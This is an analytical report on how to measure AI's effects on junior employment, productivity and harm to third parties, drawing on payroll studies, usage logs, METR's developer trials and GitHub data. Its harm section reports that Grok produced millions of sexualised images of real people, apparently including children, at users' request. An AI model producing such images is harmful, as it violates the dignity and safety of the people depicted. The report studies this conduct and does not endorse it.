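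A general slowdown in hiring could also have the same effect without AI. Employers have been hiring and losing fewer people since 2022. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter the labour market at 22 or later, and newcomers can get work only if employers are hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that seldom require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this explanation is much weaker.

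Adjusting for education reduces the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved from 18 to 9 points. In a sample with a shorter history, it fell from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps graduates who studied through the pandemic learned less, or demand for them weakened for some other reason. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range. The data can't show which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 per cent, so few jobs have similar graduate shares but different exposure to AI.

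Researchers also disagree about how much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring is due to remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and found that most of the link remained after accounting for remote work.

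ADP's clients may also not be representative of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for young workers was about 13 points in the ADP sample, but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that figure was not distinguishable from zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared young with older workers in the Current Population Survey and found a relative shortfall of about 12 or 13 per cent, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed. The shortfall is large because the calculation also subtracts the trend among older workers.

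On this evidence, hiring of young people into jobs exposed to AI has probably slowed, but the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. AI probably contributes to it, because the gap has kept growing as AI has spread and is largest where AI could replace the work. How much AI contributes is unknown, but the Danish comparison is a serious reason to think its share was small up to the end of 2024.

### Payroll studies that take their scores from logs

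Several of these results depend on usage logs, even though the employment figures do not.

| Study | Employment data | Source of the AI measure | Result for workers aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | US household survey | Claude logs, combined with ratings of what AI could do | 14 per cent lower entry into exposed jobs |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, main result | ADP payrolls to June 2026 | Ratings of what AI could do | Employment 19 per cent below its expected level |
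| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, result on automation | ADP payrolls to June 2026 | Claude logs | Employment growth about 10 points lower per standard deviation of automated use |
| Lodefalk and colleagues | Swedish registers to June 2025 | AI benchmark results matched to occupations | Employment 5.5 per cent lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish registers to December 2024 | Workers' answers about their own and their employer's use | No difference between workplaces that encouraged AI and others |

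Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main ADP result does not rely on usage logs, and they found similar patterns with five other exposure scores, one of which came from Copilot conversations. Their claim about the mechanism does rely on logs. Using the shares of each type of use that Anthropic published, they found that young workers' employment declined in occupations where users mostly had Claude do the task, but not in those where users mostly worked with Claude on it. They call this their most direct evidence on how AI affects jobs.

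But the data release behind the main analysis covers only Claude's consumer app. The furniture shop's support system runs on the API, so the software that replaced six people would have added nothing to customer service's automation score. The four remaining workers, with their 20 chats a day, would have made the occupation look more like a case of augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with later releases that include API traffic and found an effect of about 8 points instead of 10. That is reassuring about the missing API traffic, but not about the use of other companies' models.

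### Asking employers why they are not hiring

Payrolls record how many people a firm employs, but only its managers know whether they would otherwise have employed more. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 report that it had previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside users' sessions. In November it published *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Microsoft's study of Copilot has the same title.

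In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026), two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating a job that someone held. Most of the reductions were at companies that, like the bicycle shop, expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90 per cent after it assigned an AI agent to check documents against its rules.

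These answers explain why a company never posted a vacancy, which neither a log nor a payroll records. They also fit the payroll and register studies, in which the change comes through hiring. They are much weaker evidence about the whole economy. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers interviewed only US companies and chose them for variety rather than representativeness. All of them were paying Anthropic customers, so the sample excludes companies that tried AI and dropped it, use only a rival's model, or have lost business to competitors with AI. The researchers interviewed people who still work at these firms, not those who left or applicants who never heard back.

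An interview cannot test a manager's claim that AI saved six hires either. The manager is guessing what would have happened without it, and may prefer crediting AI to admitting that sales were weak. Managers also have reasons to play down layoffs. The two-thirds figure could therefore be too high and the count of two layoffs too low.

According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), nine of the 58 companies in the study had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal adds that much of the reduction fell on offshore contractors. If the furniture shop had bought its support from a firm in Manila, it could have ended the contract without dismissing any of its own employees. An interviewer who asked about layoffs would have heard of none, and the six lost jobs would never have been on a US payroll.

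A month earlier, Anthropic had published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own staff that shows how much more a developer can learn by joining its usage data to personnel records. The researchers had employment records, data on how each employee used AI, measures of output, and notes from hiring decisions. They found that output rose as the same employees took up new AI tools, and that by August the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour of human work.

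Over the same period, Anthropic hired proportionally fewer juniors. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes figures showing that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 per cent between early 2025 and 2026, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. The company also tripled in size. If its technical departments did too, then for every 100 technical staff at the start there are now 300, and the number of juniors among them has doubled from 21 to 42. If hiring also tripled, the number of juniors hired stayed the same, since 9 per cent of 300 is 27. The figures show that Anthropic's growth is creating few junior jobs, but not that it hires fewer juniors than before.

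In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026). This evidence is stronger than the customer interviews because the researchers could compare the managers' answers with hiring records. But Anthropic employs unusual people, sells the product under study, and was expanding very fast, so the study is a poor guide to a shop or a hospital. It also leaves out people who applied and got no offer, and people who saw no junior post to apply for. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, as Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock-market listing. A company that sells automation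 may benefit from claims that its tools replace junior staff, even if those claims are also bad publicity.

### What payrolls and registers leave out

Unlike logs, administrative data include workers whether or not they use AI, because employers report everyone they pay. Employers file these reports every month for tax or wage purposes and aren't asked about AI, which removes much of the temptation to give a fashionable answer. In Sweden and Denmark, the registers cover practically all employees. In the United States, researchers have to rely on private payroll companies for data as fast and detailed, so their samples reflect each company's mix of clients.

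Payrolls record only employees, so a freelance translator or illustrator who loses half of her commissions to AI never appears in ADP's data. Lodefalk and colleagues note that more young Swedes now work for themselves through online platforms, which could make employment seem to fall when people have only changed how they work. The main ADP sample also excludes part-time and temporary workers (although adding them gave similar results), and few of its firms have fewer than ten employees. Because the sample follows the same firms throughout, it misses jobs at companies that opened or closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar trends when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has too few small start-ups to show whether young workers are finding jobs there instead.

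Pay records can also miss a change in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between exposed and unexposed workers, but their data exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI.

These records also don't show who uses AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard had to run their own survey. Records of software purchases would be an ambiguous substitute. SIEPR reports that employment at firms that adopted AI for business grew by 10 per cent in the following two years, mostly at the firms that spent the most per employee, but growing firms may simply buy more software. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger studied US résumés and job advertisements and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI. However, they had to infer adoption from the advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard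 doubt that this captures the use of ordinary chatbots.

Payroll records also omit the reason a worker left, unless the law makes employers report it. When six workers disappear from the furniture shop's payroll, the record is the same whether the shop replaced them with AI, lost a large customer or moved its support abroad. A worker who moves to a firm that uses a different payroll company disappears from ADP's data just as one who can't find another job does.

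People who never start work are the hardest to trace. A graduate who would have become a support worker at the bicycle shop has no previous employer and has not yet worked in that occupation. In Sweden she may not yet qualify for unemployment insurance, and Lodefalk and colleagues warn that the social-insurance system may not register her. They recommend that governments check whether the number of jobless graduates is growing faster in the fields most exposed to AI, which would require linking education records to employment registers.

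## Can a log show what difference AI made?

Logs are incomplete even for the people in them. The tile-shop owner's entry ends with the conversation, so it doesn't show what happened to her afterward. It also doesn't show what would have happened to her without Claude, and we would need to compare the two to know what difference AI made.

### Claude's estimates of the time it saves

Anthropic has tried to fill both gaps by having Claude estimate what is missing. In November 2025, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic published a study of 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai. For each one, Claude estimated how long a skilled professional would have needed without AI and how long the user took with it. The saving is

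time saved = 1 − (time with AI / time without AI)

Claude estimated that the average task would have taken a professional about 90 minutes and that AI cut that time by about 80 per cent. The estimated savings ranged from 20 per cent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 per cent for compiling information from reports.

The time with AI covers only the conversation. Suppose the shop owner would have needed 20 minutes to write her letter alone and spent 4 minutes with Claude, a saving of 80 per cent. If she then spent 6 minutes checking the dates and softening a threat, she saved 50 per cent. If she disliked the result and wrote her own letter from scratch, she spent 24 minutes, 4 more than she would have without Claude. The transcript could be identical in all three cases. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they can't count work outside the chat and that their estimates may therefore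 be too high.

The time a task would take without AI is easier to check, at least for software. Tamkin and McCrory gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 tasks from open-source projects whose developers had tracked their hours. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the recorded times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, which is impressive given how little Claude had seen. Claude's answers also barely changed when Tamkin and McCrory reworded the question, though consistent answers can still be wrong. But Claude guessed too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, and the test included no legal or management tasks, which Claude estimated to be the longest.

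METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried the method on its own staff, whom it could question about the results. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts that seven employees produced with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in them, and METR compared this with the time the employees spent. They appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times faster.

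METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit. Staff made their own time estimates for 34 of the transcripts, and the model's were usually longer. One reason is that people specialise, so they finish their usual tasks faster than a generic engineer would. The employees also did some tasks only because AI had made them easier. Of eight code changes that METR examined, three and a half were work that the employee would have skipped without AI, and these made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time without AI. The employees would not otherwise have spent the hours that the model estimated for those changes.

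A speed-up on some tasks also has to be averaged over the whole workday. In METR's example, a researcher who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, or 2.5 times the normal rate.

### Who judges whether Claude succeeded

A quick answer saves no time if it is wrong. For Anthropic's January 2026 report, Claude rated its own work as successful in 67 per cent of Claude.ai conversations and 49 per cent of API requests.

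The model making this judgement has only the transcript. A user who pastes a wrong figure into a report and discovers the error a week later leaves the same transcript as one whose figure was right. METR found that its own model tended to count a task as a success if the user quit without complaining. The API records are even harder to judge, because each contains a single request and reply, without the user's reaction. Anthropic compared some of Claude's judgements with a researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and describes the measures as accurate in direction but not exact. That comparison can't catch failures discovered after the conversation, because the researcher was also reading transcripts.

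Success rates also depend on which tasks people choose to give Claude. On the API, its success rate fell from about 60 per cent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 per cent for tasks of five hours or more. Anthropic notes that if users avoid requests they expect to fail, these rates will overstate what Claude can do across all tasks of the same length. A better model might not raise the rate, because users may give it harder work.

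### From saved minutes to national growth

Tamkin and McCrory turned their time savings into a figure for the whole economy using Hulten's theorem, a standard method for adding up efficiency gains. In their version,

rise in labour productivity = sum over tasks of (share of the wage bill × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

where ln is the natural logarithm. METR (2026) reduces the calculation to a single line. Claude is in regular use for tasks that make up about 11 per cent of the wage bill, and it makes them about five times faster. Since ln 5 is 1.61, productivity rises by 0.11 × 1.61, or about 18 per cent. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.8 per cent a year, which would double the growth rate the United States has had since 2019.

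The logarithm comes from assuming that workers keep spending the same share of their time on a task when it gets faster, and so do five times as much of it. If they did no more of it than before, they would save 80 per cent of 11 per cent of their time, and output would rise by only about 10 per cent. Claude also estimated the share of time each occupation spends on each task. Tamkin and McCrory also assume universal adoption, and they present the result as an exercise, not a forecast.

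In its January 2026 report, Anthropic changed some of these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| As in the original study | 1.8 |
| Savings multiplied by Claude's success rate | 1.2 (Claude.ai) or 1.0 (API) |
| Slow tasks hold back the fast ones | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Both of these changes | 0.8 (Claude.ai) or 0.6 (API) |
| Workers shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2 to 2.6 |
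| Every task with at least 15 conversations counts | About 5 |

The last row, which comes from a footnote, undermines the first. The new sample had a million conversations instead of 100,000, so it included many more rare tasks. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations. It chose that cut-off because the result matched the earlier figure of 1.8, so the agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. With the lower threshold, the larger sample nearly triples the estimated effect on the economy without any worker becoming faster.

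Anthropic's correction for failures is probably too small. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI and ten minutes with it, and AI fails half the time. The correction halves the logarithm of the sixfold speed-up, which leaves a speed-up of about 2.4. But a user whose attempt fails has lost ten minutes and still has an hour's work to do. The task therefore takes 40 minutes on average, a speed-up of 1.5. Anthropic's correction would be reasonable if workers knew in advance which parts of a task AI could handle and used it only for those.

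METR also objects that people change what they do once AI is available. For example, an engineer might spend half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. If AI doubles her speed on pull requests and she still divides her time equally, she finishes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a 33 per cent speedup. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a 50 per cent speedup. The gain in value lies between the two, because the extra pull requests are worth something but were not worth doing when each took an hour.

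A larger speed-up widens the range. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67 per cent measured on the old day's work and 200 per cent measured on the new day's work. On METR's simple assumption about what the engineer values, the gain in value is 124 per cent. Transcripts contain the new day's work, so time savings estimated from them tend towards the highest of these figures.

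Tamkin and McCrory partly avoid this problem because they weight tasks by how much of the working day they took up before AI. But a single O*NET task covers many different jobs. "Preparing memos" includes memos that Claude can write in seconds from pasted notes and memos that first need three phone calls. People bring the first kind to Claude, and the calculation applies the speed-up on those memos to both kinds. METR thinks the 1.8 figure is an overestimate for this reason.

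### Random assignment and METR's trials

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would not show what difference AI made either. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the developers who adopted AI early were producing far more code than their colleagues even before they started using it. A simple comparison would have counted this existing gap as an effect of AI.

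A field experiment randomly assigns access to AI among people doing their real work. Keen, talented and overworked people then end up in both groups in similar proportions, as do people who differ in ways nobody recorded. The group without AI provides the counterfactual that the log lacks, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the effect. Researchers can also randomize by task, so that the same person works with AI on some tasks and without it on others.

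*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR did this. In earlier experiments, developers finished coding tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, but the tasks were artificial, such as building a basic web server. Studies of real work had found gains of 14 to 51 per cent, but they measured output in lines of code and similar counts, which AI can inflate by writing longer programs or splitting one job into several.

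Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, established open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not change what counted as a task. With AI allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

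The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, while economists had predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts a cut of 38 per cent.

After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, although it had slowed them down. Asking users may therefore not be a reliable way to learn the outcomes that usage logs leave out. A log of the developers' sessions would have contained many requests that the AI answered in seconds, and a model estimating the time saved from that log would quite possibly have made the same mistake.

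The trial involved 16 developers who knew their projects extremely well and used AI tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slows developers down in general. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, and they stress that many of these are specific to that setting.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable.

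The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

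Suppose AI would save a developer 10 per cent of the time on six of her ten equally long tasks and 80 per cent on the other four. If she submits only the first six, the trial measures a saving of 10 per cent, although the average over all ten is 38 per cent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Usage logs have the opposite bias, because they contain the tasks on which people thought AI would help.

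### Activity and finished output

Software is the easiest place to see how much of a gain reaches the customer, because developers record each stage of their work. They save changes in small batches called commits, combine these into pull requests for colleagues to review, and package the program as a release that people can install. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through these stages.

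The study was not an experiment, so Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one who had not. They took the matches from exactly one year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. Anything else that changed during that year could also affect the result, but when they repeated the analysis for coding tools without AI, they found very small effects.

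The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

| Stage of work | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to the stages that people still carry out. Suppose a new feature takes two days to write and three days to review, test and release. If AI makes the writing five times faster, the feature takes 3.4 days instead of 5. Even if writing took no time, the feature would take 3 days. A provider's log mostly records activity in the early stages, where the effect of AI looks largest.

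The 180 per cent figure is an average of individual percentages, which were largest among the least active developers. For agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose 217 per cent in the least active quarter of developers and 62 per cent in the most active. The 30 per cent figure, by contrast, leaves out people who released their first program with AI's help, because Demirer and colleagues had to drop anyone who had published no releases before adopting it.

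The other part of the study covers four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps there has grown since mid-2025, but the total use that new apps get in their first three months has not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers at a single company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. An active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

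To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while such a colleague goes from 20 to 24, their output has grown by factors of 1.5 and 1.2, and the estimated effect of adoption is the ratio, 1.25. By this method, the company's developers produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests because of their own AI use. The rest of the rise was shared by all developers at the same time, and He and colleagues cannot say how much of it was due to AI. Two other statistical methods gave much smaller effects of adoption, roughly 14 and 18 per cent, and the second was not statistically significant.

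The company's usage grew much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. Anyone who used the growth in Anthropic's log to estimate the gain in productivity would have greatly overestimated it.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests on which a person left a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The company did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is decent evidence against a sudden fall in quality.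 However, He and colleagues had no data on defects or outages, and they say they did not measure the value of the added code.

### What experiments miss

Most trials are short, and the effect of AI changes over time. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and then grew with use. The heaviest users produced about three times as much by the ninth month, though productive people may simply use AI more. A trial of a few weeks would have measured little beyond the initial rise. Novelty can also make early results too high. In Demirer and colleagues' data, code completion raised commits by 61 per cent in the first ten weeks but by only 36 per cent after five months.

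The tools also change faster than researchers can publish. Developers who adopted Claude Code early saw their gains rise sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, months after METR's first trial ended. Demirer and colleagues note that most published estimates, which typically show gains of 15 to 50 per cent in fields from customer support to law, come from studies of early chatbots and code completion. Those studies are still good evidence about the tools they tested but weak evidence about agents that can work alone for hours.

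Results from one workplace may not carry over to another. He and colleagues studied a company that placed no limit on spending for AI tools, and they regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Within the company, adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022. In older ones the increase was only 12 per cent, which could have been due to chance. METR's first trial used only large, mature projects, which may partly explain why its result was so different.

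A randomized trial can also go wrong when the people with AI affect the people without it. Suppose ten developers each produce 10 pull requests a month. Five of them, chosen at random, get AI and start producing 15. The other five have to review the extra work, so they write less and produce only 8. The trial would show a gap of 7 pull requests per person, but the developers with AI gained only 5 each, and the average for the whole team rose by just 1.5, from 10 to 11.5.

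### Varying the share of people treated

Economists faced this problem long before generative AI, when they studied programmes that help unemployed people find work. If a counsellor helps one applicant get a job that another would otherwise have got, the result looks like a success in a simple trial, although no more people are employed. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in France designed to detect such displacement.

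They randomised in two stages. For each of 235 local labour markets, such as cities, they chose at random whether 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of young, educated job-seekers would be offered intensive help. Then they chose at random which individuals in each place would get the offer. Comparing people with and without the offer in the same place gives the usual result of a trial. Comparing people without the offer in places where others had it with people in places where nobody had it shows whether the programme harmed those it left out.

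Suppose that 20 per cent of job-seekers find stable work in places without the programme. In places where the programme helps half of them, 21.25 per cent of those with help find stable work, and 18.75 per cent of those without it do. An ordinary trial in these places would show a gain of 2.5 percentage points. But the overall rate there is still 20 per cent, so the programme has only changed who gets the jobs.

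The real results were similar. According to J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, people who were offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work after eight months than others in the same areas, but this advantage had disappeared by twelve months. Crepon and colleagues found that the gains came partly at the expense of job-seekers who were not offered help, especially in weak labour markets and where educated workers competed mainly with one another. They concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

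A similar trial of AI could offer free access to a different share of translators in each of many cities, including none in some, and track the earnings of all of them. If translators with AI earned more only because they took clients from those without it, the translators left out of the offer would earn less than those in cities where no one received it. This trial would be harder to carry out than the one in France, because many translators in the cities without the offer would already be using AI, and because clients can hire online, so a translator who loses work may live in a different city from the one who gains it.

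A single large company could run such a trial more easily. It could randomly choose what share of each team gets a new agent, then randomly choose which developers in the team get it, and record the hours everyone spends reviewing code as well as the code they write. It would need many teams, because people in the same team affect one another, so a thousand developers in five teams provide little more than five comparisons. The provider's log would show how much each developer used the agent, but the company would need its own records to show what each team produced.

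## How can harm to people other than the user be measured?

An employer can measure the extra reviewing caused by employees who use AI, because the reviewers are also on its payroll. Most people harmed by someone else's AI use have no such connection to the user. A provider's log identifies the account that made a request, but usually not the people harmed, such as a woman whose photograph the user uploaded, a pensioner who received a letter the AI wrote, or a company whose server the user broke into.

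### Why counting requests does not measure harm

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chat assistant to write a convincing email from a bank. Of these, 999 are security trainers, bank staff and novelists, whose emails hurt nobody. The other is a fraudster who sends the email to 50,000 pensioners, 20 of whom lose £2,000 each. Then

harm = N × r × v × d

where N is the number of requests, r is the fraction whose output someone uses against other people, v is the average number of victims for each such use, and d is the average loss per victim. Here that is 1,000 × 0.001 × 20 × £2,000, or £40,000.

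The provider knows N exactly. It can try to estimate r from the wording of requests, but the fraudster may have typed the same request as the trainers. It has no data on v or d, because everything that determines them happened after the email left the chat. If the fraudster had bought a mailing list ten times as long, the harm would probably have been about ten times greater, but the log would have been the same. If the provider had refused everyone except the fraudster, N would have fallen from 1,000 to 1, but the pensioners would have lost just as much.

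AI may have added less than £40,000 of harm, since a fraudster could have copied an old email instead and would have robbed some of the same people anyway. Measuring this added harm requires finding the victims, tracing what happened to them back to an AI system, and estimating how they would have fared without it.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to somebody's photo and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same public thread. Making such an image used to require finding a tool, obtaining a photo, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere, and Grok reduced these four steps to one (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*).

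Outsiders could count the images Grok posted on X because they were public. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used an analytics company's data rather than buying access from X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

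The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised, which implies about three million in all. The group's definition covered men, women and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. TechSpot reported another analyst's estimate of 85 per cent.

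The group also found 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, and scaled this up to an estimate of about 23,000. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age or content. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, although 23,000 was the middle of the range and the group had counted a broader category. Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* reported that Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images". His statement does not rebut the estimate, because the group also counted images of children in bikinis.

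Fontana and colleagues later made an even narrower count, of public conversations in which a user seemed to request a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected two million public conversations by having ten accounts load Grok's latest replies at random times of day. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them. An open-weight model flagged 2,643 of those as fitting the description, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3 per cent of the conversations whose images the researchers could still load.

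The difference between 65 and 3 per cent does not show how well X's restrictions worked. In January X limited Grok's image-making to paying users, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. But the campaign group's definition covered any sexualised picture of a person, real or invented.

Fontana and colleagues also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared. If all of these had been abusive, the abusive share would rise from 3 to 5.8 per cent. The true figure is probably much nearer 3, but the missing conversations may be abusive more often than the rest, because users and moderators have most reason to delete abusive images.

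xAI could have avoided most of these problems. Its own records should contain the prompts, the original photos and the deleted images. They should also cover private use of Grok's app and website, where, Conger and colleagues reported, people could still generate sexual content after X had restricted the public account. No outside estimate includes those images.

Even the full log would not show whether the person in the photograph had agreed. Fontana and colleagues looked for clues in the users' wording. In 57 of the 1,526 cases the user claimed to be the person shown, and in the rest the user referred to somebody else. The researchers stress that the wording is only a proxy for consent. A woman may ask for a revealing edit of her own picture, and her former partner can upload the same picture with the same words.

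The number of images also doesn't show how many victims there are, because one person can appear in many images. Conger and colleagues mention an older deepfake forum that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, about 11 per person. On Grok, nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, and 170 users for 56 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted appeared to be private individuals, though the model that sorted them into public and private roles was right only about half the time.

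The harm also continues after the image is requested. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that anyone with the direct link could still open images from removed posts. Outsiders can study this harm only while the platform lets them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group AlgorithmWatch's research on the problem.

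### Break-ins in autumn 2026

There is no public collection of computer break-ins to sample, so the evidence comes from the victims. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI model probe a computer system step by step with little supervision. They combined these with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

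Developers' logs record nothing when an attacker runs an open model on their own machine. They do record use through resold access, but probably under someone else's account. The requests may also look innocent, because the frameworks were originally tools for red teaming, in which an organisation has testers attack its own systems. A request to find a way into a server doesn't show whether the server's owner consented, just as Grok's log doesn't show whether the woman in the photo did.

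Japan has the best published count of victims of personal data leaks. Companies there must report a leak to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). The commission's summary, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives figures for leaks through unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Leaks affecting more than 1 million people | Number of people unknown |
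|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 22 | 197 |

Companies filed about 10 reports a day in September and 52 a day in the first half of October. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of people affected. Six of the 2,094 reports, or 0.3 per cent, each concerned more than 10 million people, so together they account for at least 60 million of the total of 260 million. That total is about twice Japan's population because, as Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) notes, it counts many people more than once.

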